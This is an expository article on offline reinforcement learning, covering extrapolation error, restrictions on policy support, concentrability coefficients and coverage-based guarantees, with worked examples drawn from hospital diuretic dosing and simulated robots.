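# Pessimism under limited data coverage in offline reinforcement learning

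## What is offline reinforcement learning, and when do data cover a policy?

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn to make decisions from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, without further interaction with the environment. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. The dataset might be a hospital's treatment records or the logs of a robot arm. The learner must use it to produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability to each possible action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, liken the dataset to the training set in supervised learning, where a program learns, say, to label photographs. The two settings differ because an image classifier usually meets pictures similar to those it was trained on. To do better than the people in the records,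 a policy has to act differently from them, and it may then run into situations that the records do not contain.

### A hospital ward as a decision process

Loop diuretics make the body pass more salt and water. Hospitals give these drugs to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, but practice varies considerably in when to start and stop them. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied offline reinforcement learning to 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital.

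Each day of a stay is roughly one step. The *state* describes the patient's condition. Software turned vital signs, laboratory results and medication records into 243 numbers, and a clustering procedure sorted the patients' days into 60 groups, which serve as the states. The two *actions* are giving the diuretic that day and withholding it. The *reward* is zero until the stay ends or reaches its eighth day, when it is 100 if the patient lives and −100 if the patient dies. A *discount factor* of 0.99 shrinks a reward slightly for each day of delay, so the reward of 100 for survival three days away counts as about 97 today. A factor near zero would instead favour treatment choices that improve the patient's numbers by the next day.

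Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Whether that assumption holds depends on how well the states are chosen. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) raises this issue in criticizing *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which described each patient by the current values of 14 variables. Two patients who need different treatment, one improving and one getting worse, can then have the same state in the model.

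The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. With the rewards Lee and colleagues use, this value depends almost entirely on the death rate. If 5% of patients die, the expected total before discounting is 95 minus 5, or 90.

That figure grades a whole policy, but it does not settle whether to give the drug to this patient this morning. For that one needs the *Q-value*: the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. No single record contains a Q-value. A record shows what happened to one patient, and what happened also reflects what the clinicians did on the later days, which may not be what the new policy would do. Most algorithms therefore build Q-values one day at a time, through the *Bellman backup*:

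$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, γ the discount factor, *s′* the next day's state and π the policy. If the policy chooses at random, the backup averages over its choices. Suppose that after a dose of diuretic, four patients in five wake up in a state whose value is currently estimated at 90, and the fifth in one estimated at 60. The average is 84 and the day itself brings no reward, so with γ = 0.99 the backup sets the Q-value of giving the drug to 0.99 × 84, or about 83.

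The 90 and the 60 are estimates, and the initial estimates are arbitrary. The procedure still works because repeated backups shrink the errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that one sweep over all states and actions cuts the largest error to at most γ times its former size, if the learner knows exactly how states follow one another. With γ at 0.99, the largest error halves in 69 sweeps or fewer. Once the Q-values have settled, the learner can improve the policy by switching to the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, combines the two steps by using the highest Q-value available in the next state for its backup.

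### Learning without trying anything out

Reinforcement learning was first developed in the online setting, where the algorithm acts, observes the result, updates its estimates and acts again, usually inside a simulator. If such an algorithm assigned far too high a Q-value to giving diuretics to patients with failing kidneys, it would choose that action, observe bad outcomes and lower the estimate over the next updates. Online learning corrects overestimates almost automatically because a high estimate leads the algorithm to try the action.

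When a policy learns by trial and error in a hospital, its mistakes can harm patients before they are corrected. Levine and colleagues think that clinicians would hesitate to treat people with even a fully trained policy, and they consider using a partly trained one out of the question. Simulation helps little because, as Jiang and Xie observe, the environment in such problems includes patients, students or customers, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Offline reinforcement learning can instead use logs of a hospital's or website's normal operation, and collecting these changes no decisions and harms no one.

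With robots, the objection to collecting new data is more often the amount of practice required. A cooking robot could practise safely enough, but it would have to practise each dish in many kitchens before the skill carried over to a new one. Levine and colleagues suggest reusing all the data the robot has recorded. Experience of making one soup with onions and meat, and another with carrots and cucumbers, may be enough to learn to make a soup with onions and carrots.

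Many standard algorithms fall between the two settings. They are *off-policy*, which means that they can learn from data that some other policy produced. They store old experience for this purpose and keep adding new experience to it. If they stop adding to it, they formally become offline algorithms, but Levine and colleagues warn that many of them then fail to learn effectively.

An offline learner cannot check its policy by trying it. In the septic shock study, Kalimouttou and colleagues used records of 14,453 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The resulting model recommended it for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians had given it to 31%, according to a summary by Jason Lesnick. Murray and colleagues point out that such a model can neither observe what would have happened under its own advice nor test that advice on anyone. *Challenges for Reinforcement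 Learning in Healthcare* (2021) mentions a learned policy that recommended *less* aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Such advice could be an improvement in treatment or the result of an error in a Q-value. An online learner would soon find out which, at some risk to the patients, but an offline learner has only the old records.

### Copying the clinicians instead

A more cautious use of the same records would be to imitate the decisions in them. The policy that produced a dataset is the *behaviour policy*, and it is often a mixture, since hundreds of clinicians may have contributed. Lee and colleagues estimated theirs as the fraction of days on which clinicians gave the drug in each of the 60 states. In state 10, clinicians gave it on 454 of 1,326 days. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, more or less adopts those frequencies as the policy. It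 needs no rewards, Q-values or Bellman backups.

A policy cloned from mediocre practice will also be mediocre. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far the clone can fall short of the best policy. One term of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but another depends on how far the demonstrator was from optimal, and no amount of data removes it. Offline reinforcement learning can in principle outperform the demonstrator because it uses the recorded outcomes. It can combine good early treatment from one hospital stay with good later treatment from another, even if no clinician ever gave both to the same patient.

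If the demonstrator was already optimal, this advantage may vanish. Kumar and colleagues show that on purely expert data, with no special structure in the problem, neither offline reinforcement learning nor cloning can guarantee a better result than the other. All of the loss comes from states that the data never reached, where neither method has information about which action is best. Using rewards starts to help when the data are noisy and the task is long, or when only a few states require exactly the right action. Earlier experiments had sometimes favored one method and sometimes the other, so cloning remains a serious competitor.

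Imitation also has trouble with unfamiliar situations. Suppose a policy trained to imitate the data errs with a small probability ε on states like those in the data. Levine and colleagues report that over a task of *H* steps, the best possible upper bound on its total number of mistakes grows with *H*²ε. If the learner could instead visit new states under its own policy and receive the correct action for each, the bound would grow only with *H*ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, *H*²ε is 10 and *H*ε is 0.1. The bounds differ because one mistake can lead the imitating policy to a state unlike any in the data, where the small error rate no longer applies and more mistakes can follow.

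### Numbers for cases that nobody recorded

With 60 states and two actions, Lee and colleagues had 120 Q-values to estimate, few enough to fit in a table. If clinicians had never given the drug in some state, it would be easy to see that there were no records for estimating the corresponding cell.

Most problems are too big for a table. A robot's camera, for example, hardly ever produces the same image twice. Learners therefore usually use *function approximation*, which replaces the table's separate entries with one adjustable formula, nowadays a neural network. They tune the network until its outputs match the Bellman backup targets on the recorded state-action pairs. Learners use a network because it also returns a number for pairs that nobody recorded. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that without some generalisation of this kind, a learner would have to visit every state and action.

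The network outputs a Q-value in the same form whether the dataset contains ten thousand similar records or none. Suppose the action is a dose, clinicians have always given between 20 and 80 milligrams, and the learner needs the Q-value of 400 milligrams. The network will still output a value, but it depends mostly on how the fitted curve happens to continue beyond the data, and it may be far too high or far too low. Researchers call an action that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state an *out-of-distribution action*, and the resulting error in the Q-value *extrapolation error*.

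### Which policies the data cover

The *support* of the behaviour policy is the set of actions, or of state-action pairs, to which it gives non-negligible probability. A learned policy needs to stay within this support, but how often it would visit each pair also matters. A policy's *occupancy* is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. *Coverage* is the degree to which the data contain the states and actions that a given policy would visit.

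An invented ward makes this concrete. A thousand patients arrive breathless, and each stays two days. On the first day clinicians give the diuretic to 300 of them; by the next morning 200 of these breathe more easily and 100 have strained kidneys. The 700 who went without are unchanged. Policy A gives everyone the drug on the first day and then stops. Policy B gives it on both days. (Over two days discounting hardly matters, and the table leaves it out.)

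| State | Action | Patient-days in the records | Share of policy A's days | Share of policy B's days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless on arrival | Give | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Breathless on arrival | Withhold | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Give | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Withhold | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Breathing more easily | Give | 10 | 0 | 33% |
| Breathing more easily | Withhold | 190 | 33% | 0 |
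| Kidneys strained | Give | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Kidneys strained | Withhold | 100 | 17% | 0 |

The data cover policy A, although it departs from what clinicians did on most first days: everything A would do has at least 100 records behind it. They do not cover policy B. A third of B's days fall on a pair with ten records and a sixth on a pair with none at all. The 700 days spent with unchanged patients do nothing for B, which never meets such patients, and another million of them would do nothing either. So it makes little sense to ask whether a dataset has good coverage without saying for which policy. (The concentrability coefficient puts a number on the mismatch: the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution.)

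The real diuretic policy resembles A. It differed from the clinicians' majority choice in only two of the 60 states. In those two, it always recommended the drug, while clinicians had given it on about a third of days. Those days still provided 454 records in one state and 568 in the other, so the value of giving the drug there is estimated from patients who received it. Clinicians may have picked those patients for reasons missing from the records, a concern that Lee and colleagues also raise.

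Coverage in this sense applies to single state-action pairs, which is a much weaker requirement than having whole sequences of decisions in the data. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with a process that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses either action with equal probability at every step. Each action makes up half of the data, but any particular sequence of 30 actions occurs only about once in a billion runs. A method that compares entire sequences therefore needs an impossible amount of data, while a method that uses states and Q-values needs very little.

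Lee and colleagues faced a version of this problem when evaluating their policies. They reweighted the recorded stays, giving more weight to those where the candidate policy would probably have made the same decisions each day, and then calculated how many stays' worth of evidence remained. Their final policy defers to clinicians in 36 states where the choice of action made little difference, and on the test data it kept the equivalent of 3,168 out of 6,805 stays. When they removed deferral from their method, no candidate kept even 10% of the stays in the validation set, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

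The records give a learner no reason to avoid policy B. The drug helped many breathless patients, and a network fitted to those records may well assign a high Q-value to giving it to patients with strained kidneys too. B then looks better than A, even though no record shows how such patients respond to the drug. A learner that applied pessimism would act on a low estimate where the data are thin, so it would rate B lower because those records are missing.

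## Why does a policy trained on fixed data drift toward actions it has misjudged?

The overestimate that makes policy B look better than it is concerns only patients with strained kidneys, but it can also affect how other patients are treated. The Bellman backup uses estimates for the next state as if they were observations, a practice known as *bootstrapping*, so errors spread from one state to another.

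### How a guess becomes a target

Take the record of a patient who received the diuretic on arrival and woke up with strained kidneys. To update the Q-value of that first dose, Q-learning computes the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The next state *s′* comes from the record, but the action *a′* does not. The maximum runs over every action open to the policy. One of them is a second dose, for which the network has to extrapolate a number. (During training, only the action can be unfamiliar in this way. Unfamiliar states turn up later, when somebody puts the policy to use.)

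The network's estimate may be too high or too low. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, who named this extrapolation error, point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019) that it is not necessarily biased in either direction. But taking the maximum over actions biases the target upward. Suppose ten doses are each worth 50, and the network's errors on them scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The ten estimates average about 50, but the highest, which is the only one used in the target, will be about 65 on average. Estimates that are too low do much less damage because the maximum excludes them.

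Training then moves the Q-value of the first dose toward the inflated target. That dose appears 300 times in the data, so the error has now reached a well-recorded action. In a longer stay, the next round of backups would carry the error back another day. Many algorithms also train a separate policy network toward actions with high Q-values. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which overestimated actions become more likely under the policy, and the policy's actions are used to compute the next round of targets.

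*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same overestimation in online Q-learning, and adds that the offline maximum can also select an action outside the dataset. An online agent soon tries the action it overrates and can then correct its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues even count the error as a possible benefit in that setting, since it leads the agent to explore what it does not know. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the error remains uncorrected.

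The action with the highest learned Q-value can lie far from the data. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest learned Q-values were almost always at the very edge of the permitted range. Layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, did not prevent this. Beyond the data, a fitted network tends to continue in a straight line, so if its estimates are rising, they are highest at the edge of the range. In the dosing example, that would be the 400 milligrams nobody ever gave.

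### An example with one state

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show the whole mechanism. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Action *a′* gives no reward and ends the episode, so its value is 0. The dataset contains only examples of *a*.

Let the approximator have a single adjustable number θ, with Q(*a*) = θ and Q(*a′*) = 1.1θ. This is a crude stand-in for what a network does when it generalises: whatever it learns about *a* spills over to *a′*, here with 10% on top. Since *a′* always has the higher estimate, the greedy backup uses it:

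$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; 1 + 0.99 \times 1.1\,\theta \;=\; 1 + 1.089\,\theta$$

| Updates from θ = 0 | Q(*a*), greedy backups | Q(*a*), backups that use only *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 101 | 24 |
| 50 | 787 | 39 |
| 100 | about 57,000 | 63 |

The greedy estimate exceeds the true value at the 27th update and keeps growing without limit. Meanwhile, the policy picks *a′*, the worthless action. If backups use only *a*, the update becomes θ ← 1 + 0.99θ, and the estimate converges to 100.

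The training loss does not reveal the error, because Q(*a*) equals its target exactly after every update. The error is in Q(*a′*), and the data contains no record of *a′* that could correct it. A million more records of *a* would not help, because they would all show the same reward of 1 and a return to the same state.

The outcome also depends on the size of the spillover. If Q(*a′*) were 1.005 times Q(*a*), the greedy estimate would converge to 198, which is wrong but finite, and the policy would still choose *a′*. If Q(*a′*) were 0.9 times Q(*a*), the maximum would select *a*, and the backups would converge to 100 without causing harm.

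Restricting the backups only partly solves the problem, because the final policy can still choose an action whose value is overestimated. When θ reaches 100, Q(*a′*) is 110, and a policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value after training ends the episode with nothing. Fujimoto and colleagues give a similar case for kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. Their problem has two states, and the dataset contains one record of the best action in each. The method backs up only recorded actions and estimates both recorded values correctly. But because it has only one example of each action, it assigns that example's value to the action in both states. It therefore picks the same action in both states, including the one where that action earns nothing.

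### Three sources of error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes, and the ward can illustrate each.

The first is *absent data*, as with the drug for strained kidneys. The estimate then depends on whatever similar pairs are in the data, and it can be arbitrarily bad.

*Model bias* arises when records exist but are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. Ten patients received the drug while breathing more easily. If the true rate of kidney strain among such patients is one in ten, there is still a 35% chance that none of these ten developed it, and a learner would then treat the second dose as harmless.

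The third cause, *training mismatch*, can occur even with plenty of data. Training minimises the average error over the dataset, so a network with limited flexibility fits the 700 untreated arrivals more closely than the rare pairs, even though a new policy may depend mostly on the rare pairs. Giving the rare pairs more weight in training helps only if the dataset contains them.

For problems small enough for a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. Let *e*(*s*,*a*) be the true Q-value of a policy π minus the value learned from the dataset, so that a negative *e* means overestimation. Let *p<sub>M</sub>* be the true probability of each next state and *p<sub>B</sub>* its frequency in the dataset, and let *Q<sub>B</sub>* be the learned Q-value. Then

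$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p_M(s'|s,a)-p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_B(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_M(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,e(s',a')$$

The first half is the error that arises at the state-action pair itself, because the data give an inaccurate estimate of where it leads. The second half is the error inherited from later pairs. If the dataset lacks a pair, the table keeps that pair's arbitrary initial value. Training mismatch does not arise, because a table fits each cell separately.

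Suppose again that there are ten patients, none of whom strained their kidneys, and that straining the kidneys leads to a state worth 60 while any other outcome leads to one worth 90. The first half of the formula gives 0.99 × [(0.9 − 1) × 90 + (0.1 − 0) × 60], or about −3, so the second dose looks about 3 points better than it is. Two thirds of the patients treated on arrival reach this state, and policy B then gives them the drug, which carries an error of about −2 back to the first dose. Policy A never gives a second dose, so π(*a′*|*s′*) is zero and no error carries back. This matches the coverage table, where errors at pairs that a policy never visits do not affect its value.

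For the same reason, the learned value of a policy is exact for every reward function only if the transition frequencies in the dataset match the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. One record per pair is enough if each action has a fixed outcome, but random outcomes may require unlimited data.

### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether real algorithms fail in this way on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. They trained it with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard off-policy algorithm. DDPG uses a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to output an action. Training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values, which replaces searching infinitely many possible movements for the one with the highest estimate.

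In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second, starting from fresh random networks, learned from that data without ever acting in the simulator. Each experiment was run with five random seeds. The second agent's value estimates were checked by starting the simulator from recorded state-action pairs, running the agent's current policy and adding up the discounted rewards.

| Experiment | How the dataset was made | Offline agent against the behaviour policy | Offline agent's value estimates |
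|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | An agent trained for 1 million steps, with heavy random noise on its actions for variety; the second agent then learned from all the stored steps | Clearly worse | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | An agent trained for 1 million steps with ordinary noise; the second agent learned from the same store of steps while it filled | Far worse in every trial | Diverged, while those of the acting agent stayed stable |
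| Imitation | A fully trained agent recorded 1 million steps of expert behaviour | Failed to learn, and soon chose actions the expert would not | Diverged rapidly |

The first and last results have other possible explanations. Expert data contain few mistakes, so a learner has little evidence that other actions are bad. The final buffer mixes a million steps from every stage of another agent's training, many of them noisy, and this mixture could explain the result. The concurrent experiment rules out both explanations. Its two agents ran DDPG on the same data over the same period, and one of them learned to hop, so both the data and the algorithm were good enough for the task.

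The agents differed in the random starting point of their networks and in that only one of them acted. When the acting agent's critic overrated a movement, the agent tried it, and the result went into the shared store. When the offline agent's critic overrated a different movement, neither agent tried it. The offline agent therefore lacked data on its own mistakes, even though the store kept growing throughout.

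This explanation predicts that a learner should do better on data from a policy that tries every action, even if that policy performs badly. Fujimoto and colleagues gave DDPG just 5,000 steps of entirely random actions in each of two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both tasks. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found something similar on larger simulated robots: TD3, a successor to DDPG, often did well on random data but failed on near-optimal data. Behavioural cloning does better on near-optimal data than on random data.

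Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a larger dataset helps. They trained SAC, another standard off-policy algorithm, on expert data from a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the Q-values were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting, but additional expert data mostly repeats actions the expert already took.

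### Divergence with nothing missing

Q-values can also diverge for a reason unrelated to unseen actions. *Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates the Q-values of one fixed policy by repeated regression. Each round fits the function to targets computed from the previous round's function, without taking a maximum over actions. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this procedure can diverge even with infinite data and exact minimisation, and even when the functions form a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function.

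Two states with one action each are enough to show it. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. Let the approximator assign θ to the first state and 2θ to the second. It represents the truth exactly at θ = 0. The data contain both states equally often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target in both states is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, because both lead to the second state. The new θ has to fit that target once with θ and once with 2θ, and least squares gives

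$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1.98\,\theta + 2 \times 1.98\,\theta}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.188\,\theta$$

Unless θ starts at exactly zero, it grows by about 19% a round forever.

The failure here comes from the regression, since nothing is out of distribution and, with one action per state, there is no policy to keep close to the data. The two targets are equal, but the approximator can represent equal values only if both are zero, so each round fits its targets badly and the next round builds on the error. As Jiang and Xie explain, the function class would have to contain the targets of every round as well as the final answer, a condition called Bellman completeness. The one-state example also has a limited approximator, since 1.1θ cannot be 0 while θ is 100, but a more flexible one would not fix that example by itself, because no record shows that *a′* is worthless.

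Diverging Q-values are therefore not enough to identify the cause of the divergence. For Hopper, the evidence suggests that the cause is unseen actions. BCQ, an algorithm that considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, produced stable estimates in the same three experiments. BCQ also computes its targets more conservatively than DDPG does, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of unseen actions, but together with the success on random data it is good evidence.

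### How far a restriction on actions contains the error

Kumar and colleagues turn the mechanism into a bound, which motivates their algorithm BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). Let ζ<sub>k</sub> be the total error of the Q-value after round *k*, measured against the optimal Q-value, and let δ<sub>k</sub> be the *Bellman error*, the gap between the new Q-value and the exact backup of the old one. Then

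$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Each round adds a new error, δ, to the discounted error from the previous round. Training reduces δ only on recorded state-action pairs. In the one-state example, δ is zero for *a* in every round, but it is 1.1θ for *a′* because the exact backup of *a′* is 0. The maximum in the backup then carries that error into the estimate for *a*.

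The natural countermeasure is to let the backup choose only among a restricted set of policies, Π. If δ now denotes an upper limit on the Bellman error over all rounds, Kumar and colleagues show that the expected shortfall of the learned policy from the best one is eventually at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta(s,a)]\big] \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big]$$

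Here μ is the data distribution. *C*(Π) is a version of the concentrability coefficient that measures how far any sequence of policies from Π can lead away from the data. It equals 1 if Π contains only the behaviour policy and can be infinite if Π allows unsupported actions. α(Π) is the largest change that restricting policies to Π makes to a backup of the optimal Q-values. A larger Π raises the first term and lowers the second.

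Kumar and colleagues restrict the learned policy's support, the set of actions it can choose. The policy may use any action to which the behaviour policy gives at least some probability ε, and may choose that action with any frequency. Suppose clinicians had picked almost at random among ten doses. With ε at 5%, all ten doses stay available and the policy can settle on the best one. If the policy instead had to choose doses with about the same probabilities as the clinicians, it would also have to pick almost at random, even with ample evidence about which dose is best.

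A small grid illustrates the difference. The goal is the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy mostly walks to the bottom-right. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from rarely visited squares into squares that the data covers well. Backups that follow the behaviour policy prevent most of this spread, but they estimate the value of walking to the wrong corner. A well-chosen restriction confines the errors to the rarely visited squares and still allows most of the route to the goal.

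The bound shows the direction of each choice's effect, but it is far too loose to predict a result. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of the bracket is 9,900. Kumar and colleagues also prove that *C*(Π) stays finite under the support restriction, but their upper limit on it can be very large. If the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach makes up 1% of the data, the limit at ε = 5% is about 9,400 times the coefficient of the behaviour policy. The argument also assumes that the Bellman error is reasonably small throughout the support. Kumar and colleagues think this plausible for flexible networks, though an action just above the threshold in a rare state may have only a handful of records. BEAR learned from random, mediocre and expert data, but its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

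### The failure in recent methods

Nearly all current offline algorithms contain some safeguard against this drift, so the useful way to study it is to loosen the safeguard. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) loosened the one in TD3+BC, a widely used algorithm from 2021 that rewards the policy for high Q-values and penalises it for its distance from the recorded actions. They tested 18 settings of the balance between reward and penalty on nine simulated-robot datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark that scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100.

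TD3+BC scored 66.6 on average across the settings with a strong pull toward the data, a range that ends at the setting with the best average. The average fell to 41.9 in a middle range with a weaker pull and to 19.3 in the loosest range, where two thirds of the combinations of dataset and setting scored below 20. One would expect this decline if the critic still overrates actions away from the data and the penalty only keeps the policy from reaching them, though the scores do not measure errors in Q-values directly. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a newer type of policy network faces the same dilemma, since a weak pull lets the policy drift to overestimated actions and a strong one makes it copy mediocre ones.

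Choi and colleagues' variant moves away from the data in four smaller steps, each constrained to stay close to the one before. It scored 79.9 in the middle range and 41.4 in the loosest, so it tolerates a weaker constraint, but it too fails when the constraint is loose enough. They identified the favourable ranges only after running the policies in the simulator. When they chose a setting on two of the robots and applied it to the third, the results were mixed.

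## How much must the data cover before a guarantee holds?

A hospital cannot try out many versions of a treatment policy on its patients and keep the ones that work, so it needs some assurance beforehand. Theorists try to provide this with a guarantee, which is a proof that, with a given number of records, the estimate of a policy's value is off by at most a given amount with high probability. Every such proof assumes some coverage, and how much it must assume depends on how the learner uses the records.

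### Weighting whole trajectories

The most direct way to estimate a policy's value from other people's decisions is *importance sampling*, the reweighting that Lee and colleagues applied to their hospital stays. It takes each recorded trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and multiplies its total reward by a weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a_1|s_1)}{\pi_D(a_1|s_1)}\times\frac{\pi(a_2|s_2)}{\pi_D(a_2|s_2)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_H|s_H)}{\pi_D(a_H|s_H)}$$

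Here π is the policy under evaluation, π<sub>D</sub> is the behaviour policy and *H* is the number of steps. A trajectory that is twice as likely under π as under π<sub>D</sub> counts double. The average of the weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of π's value, provided π<sub>D</sub> has some chance of taking each action that π takes.

The trouble is that the weight is a product. If the ratio at a single step can be as large as ρ, the weight can be as large as ρ<sup>H</sup>, and Jiang and Xie give the resulting bound on the error:

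$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\rho^{H}}{n}\log\frac1\delta}$$

*J*(π) is the true value of the policy π, *Ĵ*(π) is its estimate, *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest total reward possible, *n* is the number of trajectories, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor."

In the earlier process with one state and two actions, the behaviour policy picks either action with equal probability, while the new policy always picks the first. If the process runs for 20 steps, a trajectory has a weight of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, when all 20 of its actions are the first one, and a weight of zero otherwise. With 10,000 trajectories, there is about a 1% chance that any of them has a nonzero weight. In the other 99% of cases the estimate is zero, and if exactly one trajectory matches, the estimate is about 105 times that trajectory's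 reward. These errors average out over many datasets, but that doesn't help someone who has only one.

Yet the 10,000 trajectories contain about 100,000 records of the first action, more than enough to estimate its effect. The new policy always takes this action, and the action makes up half of the data, so the ratio is 2 instead of a million. Importance sampling cannot benefit from this because it does not account for the fact that all the trajectories pass through the same state.

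The exponent is harmless when the new policy is very close to the old one. If no ratio exceeds 1.05, the weight over 20 steps stays below 2.7. The exponent is also harmless when there is only one step, and Jiang and Xie mention that companies use importance sampling for one-step decisions. More elaborate versions reduce the error, but it still depends on the horizon in broadly the same way.

### A ratio for states and actions

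Methods based on Q-values can use the smaller ratio. Let *d*<sup>π</sup> be the occupancy of policy π and *d*<sup>D</sup> the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The concentrability coefficient is

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

In the invented ward, the records cover 2,000 patient-days. Policy A spends 50% of its days giving the drug to new arrivals, who account for 15% of the records, so the ratio is 3.3. Its highest ratio is 3.5, for withholding the drug from patients who breathe more easily (33% of its days against 9.5% of the records). Policy B's ratio is 67 for giving those patients a second dose and infinite for giving the drug to patients with strained kidneys. The coefficient is the highest ratio, so it is 3.5 for A and infinite for B. A policy identical to the clinicians' would have a coefficient of 1.

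### The basic guarantee

The coefficient enters the guarantee through a three-step argument. Let *f* be a learned estimate of the Q-values of π. Its exact Bellman backup, 𝒯<sup>π</sup>*f*, is the reward plus γ times the average of *f* at the next step under π. Computing this backup requires knowing the environment. The difference *f* − 𝒯<sup>π</sup>*f* is the Bellman error of *f*, and it is zero everywhere only if *f* is the true Q-function.

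*Telescoping.* Imagine following π from the start and adding up the Bellman errors along the way, each discounted by γ once per step. At time *t* the error contains +*f*(*s<sub>t</sub>*,*a<sub>t</sub>*) and −γ*f*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*,*a<sub>t+1</sub>*). The next error, after discounting, contains +γ*f*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*,*a<sub>t+1</sub>*), so the two cancel. This happens at every step. All that remains on average is the estimate at the first step minus the discounted rewards, which is the predicted value of the policy minus its true value. In symbols,

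$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\big[f-\mathcal T^{\pi}f\big]$$

where *J<sub>f</sub>*(π) is the value that *f* predicts. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the occupancy is scaled to add up to 1. The identity is exact, and only the pairs that π visits enter into it.

We can check the identity on the one-state example from the previous section. The careful backups there left action *a′* with an estimate of 110, but the policy that takes it has a true value of 0, so the discrepancy is 110. The identity gives the same number, because the Bellman error at *a′* is 110 and the policy visits nothing else before the episode ends.

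*Change of distribution.* Training can make the Bellman error small on average over the data, whereas the identity needs the average over the pairs that π visits. No pair counts more than *C*<sub>π</sub> times as much in the second average as in the first. For a quantity that is never negative, the second average is therefore at most *C*<sub>π</sub> times the first. The squared Bellman error is such a quantity, and taking the square root afterwards gives

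$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathbb E_{d^{D}}\big[(f-\mathcal T^{\pi}f)^2\big]}$$

*Sampling error.* Suppose the learner chooses *f* from a class ℱ of |ℱ| candidate functions, using *n* independent records. Under an assumption about ℱ called Bellman completeness, it can find one whose average squared Bellman error on the data is at most of the order of *V*<sub>max</sub>² log(|ℱ|/δ)/*n*. Substituting this gives the guarantee:

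$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

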